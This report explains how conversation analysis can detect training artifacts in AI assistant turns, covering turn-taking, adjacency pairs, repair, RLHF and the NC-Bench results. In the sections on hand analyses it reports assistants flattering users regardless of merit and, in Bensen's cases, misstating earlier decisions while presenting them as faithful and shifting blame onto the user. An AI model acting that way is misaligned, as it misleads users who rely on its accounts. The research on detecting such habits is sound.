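# Using Conversation Analysis to Find Training Artifacts in AI Assistant Dialogue

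## What conversation analysis studies and how assistants are trained

Conversation analysis (CA) is the sociological study of how people organise talk turn by turn. Analysts use recordings or logs of real interaction to describe how speakers answer, agree, correct misunderstandings and end a conversation. Developers train AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude with methods that reward responses people rate highly, and this training may distort the assistants' turns in regular ways. CA is a plausible tool for finding these distortions because analysts have spent more than fifty years describing in detail what turns do and where speakers place them.

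### Origins and central claim

Harvey Sacks began lecturing on conversation at UCLA in 1964 and then developed CA with Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson. Researchers had published fewer than twenty CA papers when Sacks died in 1975, according to Heritage's *Conversation Analysis*, but by 2020 yearly output had grown about fortyfold.

From the start, the founders insisted on studying naturally occurring talk. Many linguists of the time worked with sentences they had made up, and Noam Chomsky had argued that actual speech was too degenerate a sample to study. Sacks objected that an invented example can contain only what its audience already finds reasonable, whereas a recording contains details that nobody would have thought to invent. Other people can also replay a recording to check the analysis. In their review *Conversation Analysis*, Goodwin and Heritage (1990) add that role plays and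 experiments tend to narrow the range of things people do. This concern also applies to AI research, which often uses scripted or simulated users instead of real ones.

The central claim of CA is that a turn's meaning depends on its position as well as its wording. Heritage's example is "Someone just vandalized my car", which could be a complaint, a request for help or an excuse for arriving late. The hearer has to decide on the spot which one it is, and so whether to reply with sympathy, an offer of help or forgiveness.

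Analysts use the reply to a turn as evidence of how the hearer understood it. In one recording that Heritage discusses, a community nurse visiting a new baby remarks that he is enjoying whatever he is chewing. The father agrees. The mother says that he isn't hungry, because he has just had his bottle. An analyst can see from these replies that the father took the remark as an observation and the mother took it as possible criticism of her parenting, without guessing what the nurse had in mind. Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (1974), call this resource a proof procedure, because speakers have to show each other how they understood the previous turn and the analyst can read the same displays. In a conversation with an assistant, the user's next turn provides this evidence, but a user who is annoyed or satisfied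 may just close the window without writing one.

### The basic units

A **turn** is one party's stretch of talk before another party takes over. In the 1974 model, speakers build turns from units as short as a word or as long as a sentence, and listeners can roughly predict where a unit will end. When a unit ends, the turn may pass to someone else, under rules that apply in a fixed order. If the current speaker has selected the next speaker, for instance by asking them a question, that person must speak. Otherwise anyone else may start, and the first to start gets the turn. If nobody does, the current speaker may go on.

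Turns regularly have three parts. The first links back to the previous turn, the second does the turn's main business, and the third links forward to the next turn. In an example from the 1974 paper, two people are discussing someone's love of olives, and one says, "She eats them all the time. I understand they're fattening, huh?" The words "she" and "them" depend on the earlier talk, and "huh?" invites the other person to respond. In this report, *turn structure* means what a turn consists of, in what order, and where it comes in the exchange.

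In chat with an assistant, the software fixes the order of speakers, and the user usually waits until the assistant's turn is finished. Sacks and colleagues observed that turns get longer the more a setting allocates them in advance, with casual conversation at one end of the range and debates at the other. Long assistant turns may therefore be partly due to the medium, whatever the effect of training. Kendrick and Holler (2024), in *Conversation*, make the related point that talk becomes less conversational as participants come under more constraints. Assistant dialogue can be compared with everyday conversation without being expected to match it.

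An **adjacency pair** consists of two linked actions by different speakers, where the first makes the second expected. The simplest case is a greeting and a return greeting. The expectation is clearest when the second action is missing. *Adjacency pair* (Eilittä and Vatanen, 2025) reproduces a recording in which a child calls "daddy" three times while touching his father's neck, until the father answers "what". Other opening remarks call less strongly for a reply. In the same entry, a man shovelling out a sheep stable remarks that the muck seems bottomless, nobody answers for over half a minute, and nobody treats the silence as a problem.

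Goodwin and Heritage stress that the adjacency pair is a norm to which speakers hold each other, not a statistical regularity. A missing answer counts as missing however often people fail to answer. Similarly, if we count features in assistant transcripts and find that an assistant does something in nine turns out of ten, we know how common the habit is, but not yet whether it fits where it occurs.

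A **sequence** is an adjacency pair together with anything that prepares, interrupts or extends it. Suppose John wants to invite his friend Judy over. He first asks what she is doing, and she says she is going out, so he can drop the invitation before she has to refuse it. His question prepared for the invitation. If he had invited her and she had asked "What time?" before accepting, her question would have interrupted the pair without breaking it. Schegloff (2007) argues in *Summary and Applications*, a chapter of the standard primer on the subject, that a course of action generally holds a sequence together, rather than a shared topic. An assistant's turn can therefore stay on topic and still be the wrong action at that point in the conversation.

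A **sequence closer**, called a sequence-closing third in the CA literature, is a short turn with which a speaker treats the sequence as finished. *Sequence-closing third (SCT)* (Marrese, 2023) gives the example of a woman who offers to bring her friend something, hears "no, nothing", and says "okay". That "okay" accepts the refusal and invites no more talk about it. "Oh" can also close a sequence after a piece of news, as can "that's good" after an answer to "how are you?". Some sequences need no closer. An exchange of "bye-bye", for example, is commonly complete once both parties have said it (Schegloff, 2007, *Post-expansion*). Whole conversations take more work to end than single sequences, since speakers have to bring them to a close (Schegloff and Sacks, 1973, *Opening up Closings*).

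**Structural preference** concerns actions that have alternatives, such as accepting or declining an offer. Speakers treat one alternative as expected and deliver it promptly and plainly. They tend to delay, soften and explain the other. In another of Heritage's recordings, Edgerton offers to do some shopping for a family after an injury. Michael waits 0.7 seconds, begins with "well", calls the offer most kind, declines for the moment and explains that two boys are still at home. A bare "no" would also have declined the offer, but it would have sounded rude.

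Disagreement is sometimes the expected response. When someone criticizes themselves, for example, the friendly response is to disagree, and people do so without delay or softening. *Preference* (Pillet-Shore, 2023) also distinguishes an action from its design, or how it is delivered, because the two can conflict. For example, an acceptance that arrives late sounds reluctant. In a text chat, the pause before a response mostly reflects computing time, so an assistant's wording has to convey whatever a pause would convey between people.

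**Repair** is the set of practices speakers use to deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding, and the **trouble source** is the piece of talk being repaired. For example, a worker on a birth helpline asks a caller about a "cephalic presentation", the caller says "Sorry?", and the worker rephrases it as the baby's head being down. The caller, a retired midwife, then uses the technical word herself, so she may only have misheard. The worker has to guess because "Sorry?" can indicate trouble with either hearing or understanding. Mostovaia and Pfeiffer (2023) emphasise in *Self-repair* that repair need not involve an error. They also describe how listeners tend to wait a moment before pointing to a problem, which gives the original speaker a chance to fix it first.

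### From language model to assistant

An assistant begins as a language model that a developer trains to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. The documents include dialogue from interviews, plays, forum threads and customer-service scripts, so the model can already produce greetings and goodbyes. But it has no settled role, so it may respond to a question by answering it or by adding more questions, as if the text were a quiz.

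*Post-training* means all training after this point. It commonly starts with supervised fine-tuning. People or other models write example conversations in which the assistant responds well, and the developer trains the model to reproduce the assistant's side. The model learns the writers' habits along with the content. If most of their examples end with an offer of further help, the model will tend to end that way too, even before any rater has compared responses.

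Next, developers collect comparisons between responses. A rater sees a prompt or a partial conversation with two candidate responses and picks the better one. The rater may be a contractor, a user of the product or another AI model working from written guidelines. Nobody can rate every response an assistant might give, so developers often train a *reward model* on these choices. It takes a response in its context and returns a score, which is higher for the kind of response raters tended to choose.

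*Preference optimization* then trains the assistant to produce responses that raters, or a model of raters, score more highly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the pairs of chosen and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. Post-training now also includes rewards for checkable results, such as code that passes its tests, but these rewards less obviously affect how a turn opens or ends.

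### What a rater of single responses can miss

Raters usually judge a single response, whereas users receive a series of them. An *end-of-answer offer* is an offer or question that an assistant adds after completing its answer, such as "Would you like an example?" If two responses are otherwise equal, the one with the offer may look more attentive, and the offer creates no work for the rater, who doesn't have to reply.

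When an assistant ends an answer with an offer phrased as a question, it selects the user as the next speaker. Sacks and colleagues noted that conversations rarely end after a turn that selects the next speaker. A user who was content with the answer must now decline the offer, ignore it or accept something unwanted. This is trivial once, but if an offer follows each of thirty answers, the user keeps having to return to matters they had finished with.

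Raters may similarly overvalue praise at the start of a response. "Great question!" can seem warm to a rater who sees it once, but a user who sees it before every answer learns nothing from it about the question. An immediate guess can also look more helpful than a clarifying question, because the benefit of asking comes a turn later, in a better answer that the rater may never see.

A reward model could also score a habit highly outside the situations that raters judged. Suppose raters favoured offers of further help after explanations, but hardly any of the comparisons came from the last turn of a conversation. The reward model might still give a high score to an offer that follows "thanks, bye".

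This argument about incentives does not establish that a particular assistant picked up a particular habit this way. Raters often see the earlier turns, and a developer can ask them to judge whole conversations. Closing offers are also routine in shops and call centres, so an assistant could instead have learned them from pretraining text. A company can also request them in the standing instructions it gives its assistant.

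### Two meanings of "preference"

CA and machine learning both use "preference" as a technical term, but with different meanings. In CA, structural preference describes how speakers build a type of response, regardless of what they privately want. "No" was the dispreferred reply to Edgerton's offer whether or not Michael wanted somebody to do the shopping. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks state in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977) that their term does not refer to participants' motivations. Most of the field agrees, though Pillet-Shore records a minority view that structural preference rests on the conventional expression of personal wishes.

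*Rater preference* means preference in the machine-learning sense, a record of which of two model responses a human or AI judge chose. The judge's reasons may be good, bad or unknown.

The two kinds of preference can conflict. When a user asks an assistant to confirm a wrong date, confirmation is the structurally preferred response. A rater who knows the right date may well choose the response that corrects the user, while a rater who doesn't may choose the one that confirms the error. Raters may reward agreement partly because it is the expected form in ordinary talk, but that hypothesis needs testing, and the shared use of the word "preference" is not evidence for it.

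### What counts as a post-training artifact

A *post-training artifact* is a regular feature of a model's output that comes from post-training and does not serve the user's request. Showing that a feature is regular requires many transcripts. Showing that it comes from post-training requires comparing versions of the model, because transcripts alone cannot reveal a feature's origin. CA is equipped to answer the remaining question of whether the feature serves the request, since that depends on where in the exchange the feature appears.

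An offer after a goodbye is a clear candidate for a training artifact. The user has begun a pair that a return goodbye would complete, but the assistant opens new business instead. The same offer might be useful after a vague request. Praise before every answer is another candidate. Heritage requires that a conversational practice recur, have a specific place in a turn or sequence, and distinguish its turn from comparable turns without it. This praise meets the first two requirements but not the third. Because it doesn't distinguish one question from another, it cannot work as an assessment of the question, whereas praise for one strong paragraph in a student's draft can work as an assessment of that paragraph.

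An audit of this kind combines existing methods and has no standard procedure. It uses CA to read each turn closely in its place in the conversation. Counting how often a feature occurs requires coding, in which people or models sort turns into categories, and finding its cause requires experiments on models. Sacks, however, generally opposed both coding and experiments because he thought they presuppose what the researcher is likely to find. Conversation analysts have since used statistics and experiments to supplement close reading, and an audit would have to follow the same order, reading the transcripts before deciding what to count.

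## How to analyse assistant transcripts turn by turn

Conversation analysts read transcripts closely before they count anything. Hoey and Kendrick (2018) demonstrate the whole procedure on one small example in their methods chapter *Conversation Analysis*. In a conversation about television, Clara asks two friends whether they have seen the American version of *The Inbetweeners*. Amelia calls it awful instead of answering yes or no, and Clara agrees. Hoey and Kendrick wondered whether people who ask "have you seen" something are often inviting an opinion of it. Someone auditing an AI assistant can begin with an equally small observation, such as the assistant asking a question just after the user has written "got it".

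### Choosing and reading the logs

For assistants, the nearest equivalent of naturally occurring talk is a log of conversations that people had for their own purposes, but such logs are hard to get and rarely complete. Okada (2024), in *A Conversation Analysis of Interactions between Users and a Language Model*, let visitors to a study website choose which of their chats to share. This protected their privacy, but they knew that Okada would read what they sent and may have censored themselves. The analyst should note the model version, date and product with each log, so that the habits of two models don't end up in one description.

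The first reading should be what conversation analysts call unmotivated looking, or reading with nothing particular in mind. Hoey and Kendrick accept that researchers bring their own interests, as someone looking for training artifacts certainly does. It helps to read whole conversations, including the dull ones, and to describe each turn in ordinary words. Clift and Mandelbaum (2024), in *Discovering a Candidate Phenomenon*, report the analyst Gene Lerner's warning that using technical terms too early limits what people can see. An auditor who writes "agrees with the user, then repeats the same answer" can still consider different accounts of what the turn is doing, while one who writes "sycophancy" has already decided.

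Clift and Mandelbaum recount a discovery that began with an observation of this kind. In a radio interview, the novelist Susan Shreve said she had started writing children's books for entirely practical reasons. The interviewer suggested "Making money", and she repeated "Making money" where "yes" would have done. Schegloff collected similar repeats and found that speakers use them to confirm something they had earlier only hinted at, an action nobody had described before.

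Analysts ask "Why that, now?" of every turn. "That" refers to the turn's *composition*, its words and how they are put together. "Now" refers to its *position*, what came before it and what it starts or finishes. After describing both, an analyst can answer the "why" by saying what action the turn performs.

### Building a collection

After noticing something once, the analyst looks for more cases. Hoey and Kendrick searched their transcripts for "have you seen" and found other questions that drew opinions. They also found "have you had fried green tomatoes?", which drew the same kind of response, so they widened their description to cover any question about a past experience. They ended with 27 cases. Schegloff once suggested that 60 are enough. Published collections vary in size, but Clayman (2024) calls them numerically modest in *Working with Collections in Conversation Analysis*.

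When analysing assistants, it is best to choose one position and collect everything that occurs there. For example, a collection of assistant turns straight after the user's sequence closer should include both the turns that contain a new question and those that don't. A text search for "would you like" finds offers, but not the places where an assistant could have made an offer and stopped instead. Hoey and Kendrick give this as one reason analysts never rely on searches alone.

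Some cases resemble the pattern being studied but don't belong in the collection. In one of Hoey and Kendrick's recordings, a mother asks her daughter whether she has ever heard the expression "clothes horse", and neither goes on to give an opinion of it. The mother is dealing with a word her daughter didn't understand, whereas every other question in the collection opens a new line of talk. Another speaker asks, "Did you see BBC Breakfast this morning?" This also draws no opinion, apparently because it concerns one particular broadcast. Hoey and Kendrick excluded both cases and tightened their description each time. An assistant audit would meet similar cases. For example, a user halfway through installing a program might write "got it", and the assistant might ask whether to go on to the next step. This question also follows a closer, but it helps to complete a task that is still under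 way.

A *deviant case* departs from the pattern, and someone in the conversation treats it as a departure. In Hoey and Kendrick's example, Molly asks, "Have you seen other Jack", meaning a mutual friend. Hannah says nothing for 0.4 seconds. Molly adds "recently", and Hannah then answers without giving an opinion of Jack. By adding the word, Molly changes her question from one about experience in general to one about the last few days. Hoey and Kendrick had drawn the same distinction when they excluded the BBC question, and here a speaker relies on it.

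Deviant cases can show that a pattern is a norm and not just a frequent habit, as when a questioner who gets no answer asks again. In assistant logs, the equivalent would be a user who writes "I said no thanks" after yet another offer. An auditor should also check what was different about the user's previous message when the assistant wrote "You're welcome" and stopped.

### Checking the next turn

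Analysts interpret a turn by looking at how the next speaker replies to it, a practice called the *next-turn proof procedure*. *Next-turn proof procedure* (van Burgsteden, 2023) illustrates it with a remark about the weather, "beautiful day out isn't it?", and the reply "Yeh it's just gorgeous". The second speaker treats the remark as something to confirm by saying "yeh", and as an opinion that calls for a matching one by saying "gorgeous". An analyst can therefore argue from the recording that the remark was both a request for confirmation and an opinion that invited another.

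Okada used the procedure to separate real questions from tests. One user asked about a concept in occupational psychology and, after the answer, wrote "that's pretty good", which suggests that the user already knew the answer and was checking the system. Okada labelled a question a quiz only if the user then assessed the answer or the question was trivial. By this standard, 14% of the conversations contained a quiz. This is probably an undercount, since many people who test a system don't say how it did.

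Despite its name, the procedure does not provide proof. Van Burgsteden cites Schegloff's warning that a turn has a meaning of its own, even if nobody replies. People can also reply evasively. In a rape trial, a defence lawyer suggested to the witness that she had known the defendant was interested in her, and she replied that he had asked how she had been. An analyst who took her answer literally would miss that the lawyer was making an accusation and that she was resisting it. Analysts therefore also examine how speakers repeatedly use the same wording in the same position, and this second kind of evidence matters a great deal when one party is a machine.

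### Counting last

Once the description is stable, the analyst can turn it into a code, which is a rule for deciding whether a turn counts as a case. Hoey and Kendrick give an example of what counting can then add. The 1977 paper on repair reported that listeners wait before pointing out a problem, but gave no timings. Kendrick later measured the gap and found it was most often about 700 milliseconds, compared with 300 before answers to yes/no questions. The same study found that people who correct another speaker outright do so without delay, which the 1977 paper did not predict.

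An analyst auditing an assistant also has to choose a denominator. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 assistant turns, of which 50 follow a sequence closer, and 40 of those 50 contain a new question. These questions appear in 4% of all turns, but in 80% of the turns where a question would reopen a finished conversation. The 80% figure describes the habit, and the analyst can calculate it only after defining which turns follow a sequence closer. The section "How reliable the coding is" covers whether two people would apply the code in the same way.

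### A worked example

In an invented eight-turn exchange, a user types, "how long do I boil an egg" (turn 1). The assistant replies, "Great question! Seven minutes for a soft yolk, eleven for a firm one. Would you like some tips on peeling?" (turn 2). The user writes, "no thanks, got it" (turn 3), and the assistant responds, "You're welcome! Are you making breakfast or a salad?" (turn 4). The user answers, "breakfast" (turn 5), and the assistant writes, "Perfect choice! Would you like some ideas for side dishes?" (turn 6). The user replies, "no. is that 7 min from when the water boils?" (turn 7). The assistant answers, "Great question! Yes, lower the egg into boiling water and start timing. Would you like a summary?" (turn 8).

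The user's question in turn 1 opens an adjacency pair, and the answer in the middle of turn 2 completes it. "Great question!" assesses the question, though the question is unremarkable. The offer of peeling tips opens a second pair, so the user is now expected to reply.

In turn 3, the user deals with the two pairs separately. "No thanks" declines the offer and "got it" closes the question about boiling. The user doesn't respond to the praise, an omission that is easy to overlook.

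In turn 4, "You're welcome!" is slightly wrong because it is a reply to thanks, but "no thanks" was a refusal. The assistant then asks about the user's plans straight after a sequence closer, although no unfinished task requires the question.

The user's one-word answer in turn 5 is weak evidence that they wanted to be asked, because people are expected to answer questions. A measure of engagement might still count it as a success. In turn 6, the assistant replies "Perfect choice!", although the user had reported a fact about their morning, not made a choice.

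In turn 7, the user now declines with a bare "no", which may show impatience, although one case isn't enough to tell. The user also returns to turn 2, which left unclear whether the seven minutes start from cold water or from boiling. The "got it" in turn 3 therefore displayed an understanding that turned out to be incomplete. The assistant's follow-up questions were about peeling, breakfast and side dishes, never the timing. They may still have kept the conversation open long enough for the user to notice the gap, but a user can type a new question without being invited to.

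In turn 8, the assistant answers the question, and this time its praise has some basis, since the user has found a real ambiguity. But it uses the same words as in turn 2, so the user cannot tell that this praise is better founded. The user does not reply to the last offer, perhaps because they were satisfied, annoyed or busy with the egg.

The exchange suggests some hypotheses about training, each with a rival explanation.

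| Feature | What reward training may have contributed | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Praise before an answer (turns 2 and 8) | Raters chose warm openings, whatever the question | The example conversations used in supervised fine-tuning began this way |
| Offer after a complete answer (turns 2 and 8) | Raters judged single responses and never had to decline an offer | The company's instructions ask for follow-up suggestions |
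| New question after a sequence closer (turn 4) | The reward model saw few endings and scores questions highly there too | The company's instructions ask the assistant to keep users talking |
| "You're welcome" after "no thanks" (turn 4) | Probably nothing | In ordinary text, "you're welcome" often follows "thanks" |

As the last row shows, an odd turn may not come from reward training. To choose between the explanations in the other rows, a researcher would have to compare versions of the model or change its instructions.

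### The limits of chat logs

Chat software enforces strict alternation, so the assistant has to reply when a user writes "got it", whereas a person might just nod. An auditor therefore cannot fault an assistant for replying to a closing message, only for what the reply contains. Users also cannot say "mm hm" or "okay" during a long answer to show that they have heard enough. Some products let them stop the response partway, but the log may not record that they did.

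Logs of text chat also lack overlap and meaningful pauses. A timestamp may show that a user took four minutes to reply, but the user could have been thinking or doing something else. Okada cites a 2019 review by Meredith, which found that adjacency pairs, openings and repair occur in online talk, in forms adapted to the medium. Meredith also noted that many of the studies analysed only the text, not what the user was doing at the time.

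Voice recordings preserve the timing of turns, but that timing can mislead. Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář (2025), in *Everything Counts*, filmed visitors talking to Pepper, a museum robot, in 2022, and people using ChatGPT's voice mode at home in 2025 while they played cards or read the newspaper. In both settings, people adjusted how they talked because the machine might respond to anything it heard, including remarks meant for someone else. Rudaz and colleagues infer from OpenAI's technical documentation that ChatGPT's voice mode detected the end of a turn by waiting for silence. If so, an interruption by the assistant could come from the silence detector rather than from how the developer trained the language model.

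Users who leave without responding to the assistant's last message are a larger problem for an audit. One of Okada's users was writing an email about raising a freelance rate and repeatedly asked for a shorter and less formal version. The conversation ends with another attempt by the assistant, so we can't tell whether the user was happy with it. Users who do end with a complaint or a thank-you may not resemble the rest.

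Finally, users never see the system prompt, which holds the company's standing instructions to the assistant, so a log exported by a user won't normally include it. If the prompt includes an instruction to end every answer with a suggestion, the analyst will find a regular pattern that may have little to do with training. Saved memories about the user can have a similar effect. The analyst should obtain the full input where possible, or run the same model with no system prompt and see whether the pattern remains.

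### What hand analyses have found

Okada's thesis covers 58 conversations from 45 non-expert users, recorded between October 2023 and March 2024. Okada followed the order described above, first making free notes, then identifying what users were doing in a subset of the conversations, and then coding the whole set. In 72% of the conversations, users tried to find out what the system could do or to get a better response, by asking what it was, testing it or rephrasing their requests. In a sample of 58 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where more expert users compare models, the figure was 21%. The comparison is rough because the Arena conversations were much shorter and the site asks its visitors to rank responses.

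The thesis is less useful for finding training artifacts because Okada studied the users rather than the assistant's habits. The model, gpt-3.5-turbo, is also several generations old. Still, some of its turns would interest an auditor. When users objected to its choice of words, it gave way every time. When a user pointed out that a bagel shop it had recommended was closed, it replied, "Thank you for bringing this to my attention." Okada notes that this implies someone will correct the information, which was not necessarily true.

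*Developing Interactional Competence in the Era of ChatGPT* (Waring, 2026) comes closer to auditing the assistant's side of the conversation. It compares 30 spoken conversations between language learners and ChatGPT with 30 between learners and proficient human speakers. ChatGPT used a narrow range of actions. It typically praised what the learner had said, gave a reason for the praise and asked for more. For example, it told a learner preparing for a job interview that this was exciting and that interviews can be intense but rewarding, then asked three questions in a row.

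Waring calls ChatGPT a "perpetual cheerleader" because it praised learners regardless of what they had managed to say. When one learner broke off mid-sentence and fell silent for three seconds, ChatGPT responded, "that sounds great". A human partner in the comparison group also praised a learner's plan to see the film *Wicked*, but only after asking which film it was and whether the learner had seen it before. Waring also calls ChatGPT a "perpetual expert" because it kept offering help and asserting knowledge, and never treated anything the learner said as news.

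ChatGPT also moved on when it should have checked what a learner had said. When one learner said she had seen the opera *Moby Dick*, ChatGPT remarked after three seconds that *La Bohème* is such a classic. Another learner didn't recognise the word "genres" and asked ChatGPT to spell it, but ChatGPT explained and spelled "thriller" instead. The *La Bohème* reply could come from a speech-recognition error, because the software can replace an unclear phrase with one that is likely in context, and *La Bohème* is likely after a question about opera. Waring argues that the two titles sound too different for a mishearing, which would be reasonable if the listener were human.

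All the conversations began from a prompt that set up a chat between classmates and said to "keep the conversation going", so ChatGPT's constant questions are poor evidence about its training. Its praise is better evidence, because the human partners worked from the same prompt and did not praise every turn. Waring describes the patterns as prevalent but doesn't count them, so a follow-up study could measure how often praise comes after a learner's unfinished sentence.

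In *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue*, Bensen (2026) proposes treating the transcript as a forensic record. People who work with an assistant for hours rely on the conversation to establish what they decided. Bensen describes cases in which the assistant misstates an earlier decision but presents its version as faithful. In one, a frustrated programmer said they would return to a framework and unify it later, but needed to get out of a loop that day. The assistant replied, "Got it. That's the right call today", and set out a plan that included "no 'later we'll unify'", which turned a postponed commitment into something to avoid.

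In Bensen's other case, a user asked whether "we" were sneaking material into the wrong section of a jointly written document. The assistant agreed that "you've been sneaking" it in, which shifted responsibility for a shared mistake onto the user.

According to Bensen, ordinary repair works badly here. A speaker who has been misunderstood can usually correct the misunderstanding in the next turn, but these replies sound like agreement, so the user may not notice anything to correct. A user who does notice has to dispute what the assistant treats as settled. The next-turn proof procedure can also fail, because a user who hasn't noticed the problem will carry on as normal. The analyst has to compare each restatement with the turn it supposedly restates, however far back that is.

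Bensen showed the programming exchange to models from ten families, and none identified the reversal without help. This suggests that an automated check could miss it too. But the evidence is thin. Both cases come from Bensen's own working sessions, Bensen alone judged the models' responses, and the wording of the test changed during testing. The proposed causes are based partly on models' explanations of the error, which are not reliable evidence of how a model works. The paper gives auditors a good reason to check restatements, but it doesn't establish how common the problem is or whether reward training contributes to it.

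### If the model understands nothing

CA relies on the understanding that participants display, but an assistant that writes "Got it" may not have understood anything. Rudaz and colleagues argue that people use the norms of conversation as a resource for acting together, while a voice agent that waits for silence merely follows a rule. Their argument is most convincing for turn-taking software, since a language model at least chooses its words in light of the whole conversation. Even so, the system that told Bensen's programmer "Got it" had just reversed what the programmer said. Pütz and Esposito raise a related problem about repair, which is covered in "How assistants ask for clarification and respond to correction".

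One answer is that CA analysts set aside questions about cognition even when all the speakers are human, as Hoey and Kendrick say. More importantly, an audit can draw its evidence from the replies of the user, who does understand the conversation. "No thanks, got it" is evidence of what the user took the assistant to be doing, whatever was happening inside the model. An auditor can also establish that an assistant asks new questions after sequence closers, and that users tend to decline those questions, without deciding whether the assistant knows what a closer is.

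With this answer, analysts lose about half of the usual evidence. When people talk to each other, analysts can see a norm in the conduct of both parties. If an assistant apologises for asking too many questions, the apology doesn't show that it recognised a norm and broke it, because apologising after a complaint may itself be a trained habit. Only users can supply the evidence that makes a deviant case useful. The audit can describe what an assistant's turns do and how users deal with them, but not what the assistant was trying to achieve. If users close the window without replying, the audit has no evidence of their reaction, and researchers would need to interview them or ask them to rate the conversation.

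## Automated tests built on conversation analysis

Okada analysed 58 conversations by hand and Waring analysed 60, but a company that runs an assistant may have millions, and each new version of the model can bring new patterns of behaviour. Researchers have therefore begun to turn CA findings into libraries of conversational patterns, controlled tests of models, and detectors that search recordings or logs. This software can process far more talk than an analyst can read, but its designers have to decide beforehand which parts of the context matter.

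### A library of patterns

The IBM Natural Conversation Framework, which Robert Moore set out in 2018, is a library of more than 120 patterns for chatbot designers. Each pattern lists a few actions in order and who performs them, and is not tied to a topic. In the pattern for a sequence closer, the user asks something, the agent responds, the user acknowledges the response, and the agent either checks whether there is anything else or says nothing. In an example from *NC-Bench* (Moore, An and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for their out-of-pocket maximum, learns that it is $3,000 and says "All right". The agent then asks whether they would like to know anything else.

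The patterns draw on Schegloff's account of how adjacency pairs grow into longer sequences. The patterns are not tied to a topic, so a designer can use the same one for a bank and a coffee shop, and can add new ones from the conversation analysis literature.

However, a library turns descriptions into recommendations. An analyst who reads a recording can see whether the speakers treat more talk as welcome at that point, but the library lists the same one or two acceptable responses to every "All right". "Is there anything else?" is routine at a service desk but would be tiresome from a friend, or from an assistant after every answer. An auditor who treats the library as the standard could therefore overlook a habit because the library recommends it.

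### From patterns to tests

Developers often judge dialogue systems by how human, coherent or fluent they seem. In *Interactive probes*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) object that such scores don't target particular abilities and rarely show what to fix. They propose testing sequences of actions, a level between the single response and the whole conversation. An interactive probe sets up the start of a sequence to test how the system takes part in it. They sketch first probes for repair and for tellings, in which one party recounts something to another. They want the method to stay flexible because people can perform the same action in an open-ended number of ways.

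Such probes are hard to automate. In repair, for example, what the tester should say next depends on what the system has just said, so a fixed script soon stops making sense. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, handled this by building follow-up questions from each model's own answer (see "How assistants ask for clarification and respond to correction"). NC-Bench avoids the problem by testing one turn at a time.

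### How NC-Bench works

NC-Bench covers 14 patterns from the IBM framework. One is the *sequence abort*, in which a user cancels what they were doing with words such as "never mind". To test it, Moore and colleagues wrote short dialogues. In one, a shopper asks a used car salesman for an electric sedan under thirty thousand, the salesman has none, and the shopper says "Never mind." The researchers removed the salesman's final turn and gave the rest to the model under test.

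The model also had instructions to play the salesman, find out the type of car, the fuel and the price range, ask for one detail at a time, and keep each response to about one sentence. It then wrote the missing turn.

Next, Mistral Large served as an *LLM judge*, a language model that classifies or scores another model's output. It labelled each sentence of the new turn by its action, using defined labels such as "answer", "apology" and "acknowledgment". A fixed rule, rather than the judge, then determined whether the turn passed. After "never mind", a model passes if it acknowledges the message, apologises, responds to thanks, changes the topic or says nothing. It also passes with a *pre-closing*, a turn such as "anything else?" that offers to end the conversation but lets the other party raise something more. It fails if it goes on answering. The section "How reliable the coding is" covers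 how far the judge agreed with a human annotator.

Each model was tested on 720 items. A basic set of 180 uses everyday talk, and another 180 add a Wikipedia passage for the model to answer from. The other 360 involve more complex requests, in which the model has to collect details before it can, for example, recommend a hotel or book a trip.

### What the seven models did

In the first two sets, every model passed at least 95% of the items that called for a plain answer to a question or a follow-up question. Failures were concentrated in four patterns, shown here for all models combined.

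| What the user does | Responses that passed | Commonest failure |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the agent to repeat its last turn | 21.2% | Rephrasing it (71% of failures) |
| Asks something the supplied passage doesn't cover | 47.1% | Answering anyway (100%) |
| Closes the sequence, as with "got it" | 75.2% | Answering further (81%) |
| Cancels, as with "never mind" | 83.6% | Answering further (57%) |

Moore and colleagues illustrate a failure after a closer with a user who asks about family resemblance in Wittgenstein's philosophy, gets an answer and says "Got it." The agent then explains family resemblance again, accurately but unnecessarily. They conclude that in all four patterns, models produce more content where they should produce less.

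The averages don't show how widely the models differed, with some often continuing to answer after "got it" and others rarely doing so. The published percentages work out to 104 failures after closers, 54 of them from Meta's two Llama models. Those two models also produced 49 of the 69 failures after cancellations. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only closed-source model tested, passed 56 of 60 closers and 59 of 60 cancellations.

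The overall scores also varied between the three sets. In the table, "2B" means two billion parameters, the usual measure of a model's size.

| Model | Everyday talk | With a passage | Complex requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 2B | 81.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% |
| Granite 8B | 85.6% | 77.8% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3B | 75.0% | 70.0% | 67.2% |
| Llama 8B | 78.3% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| Qwen 3B | 91.1% | 86.1% | 62.2% |
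| Qwen 7B | 91.1% | 85.0% | 75.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 85.6% | 75.6% |

Model size did not predict the scores. The smallest model scored highest on complex requests, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Moore and colleagues describe as much larger than the others, ranked in the middle on two of the sets. Qwen 3B tied for first on everyday talk but came last on complex requests.

Within a model family, though, the larger model did better in six of the nine comparisons and tied in one. In the other two, the smaller model led by two items out of 180 and eight out of 360, which could easily be chance. Size may well help a little when the developer and training recipe stay the same. On everyday talk, family mattered more. Moore and colleagues infer that training data and alignment choices shape these abilities more than size does. That is plausible, but the families differ in so many ways that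 the scores can't show which difference was responsible.

### Do the failures come from training?

Moore and colleagues suggest that the Llama models kept answering because of "over-alignment toward helpfulness", and that models rephrase instead of repeating because developers fine-tuned them against repetition. Both explanations are conjectures, because NC-Bench did not compare any model before and after the training in question. Claude Haiku 4.5 also complicates the first explanation, because it had the best record on closers even though Anthropic presumably trained it heavily to be helpful. Perhaps Anthropic's training also taught it when to stop, but the benchmark can't show that either.

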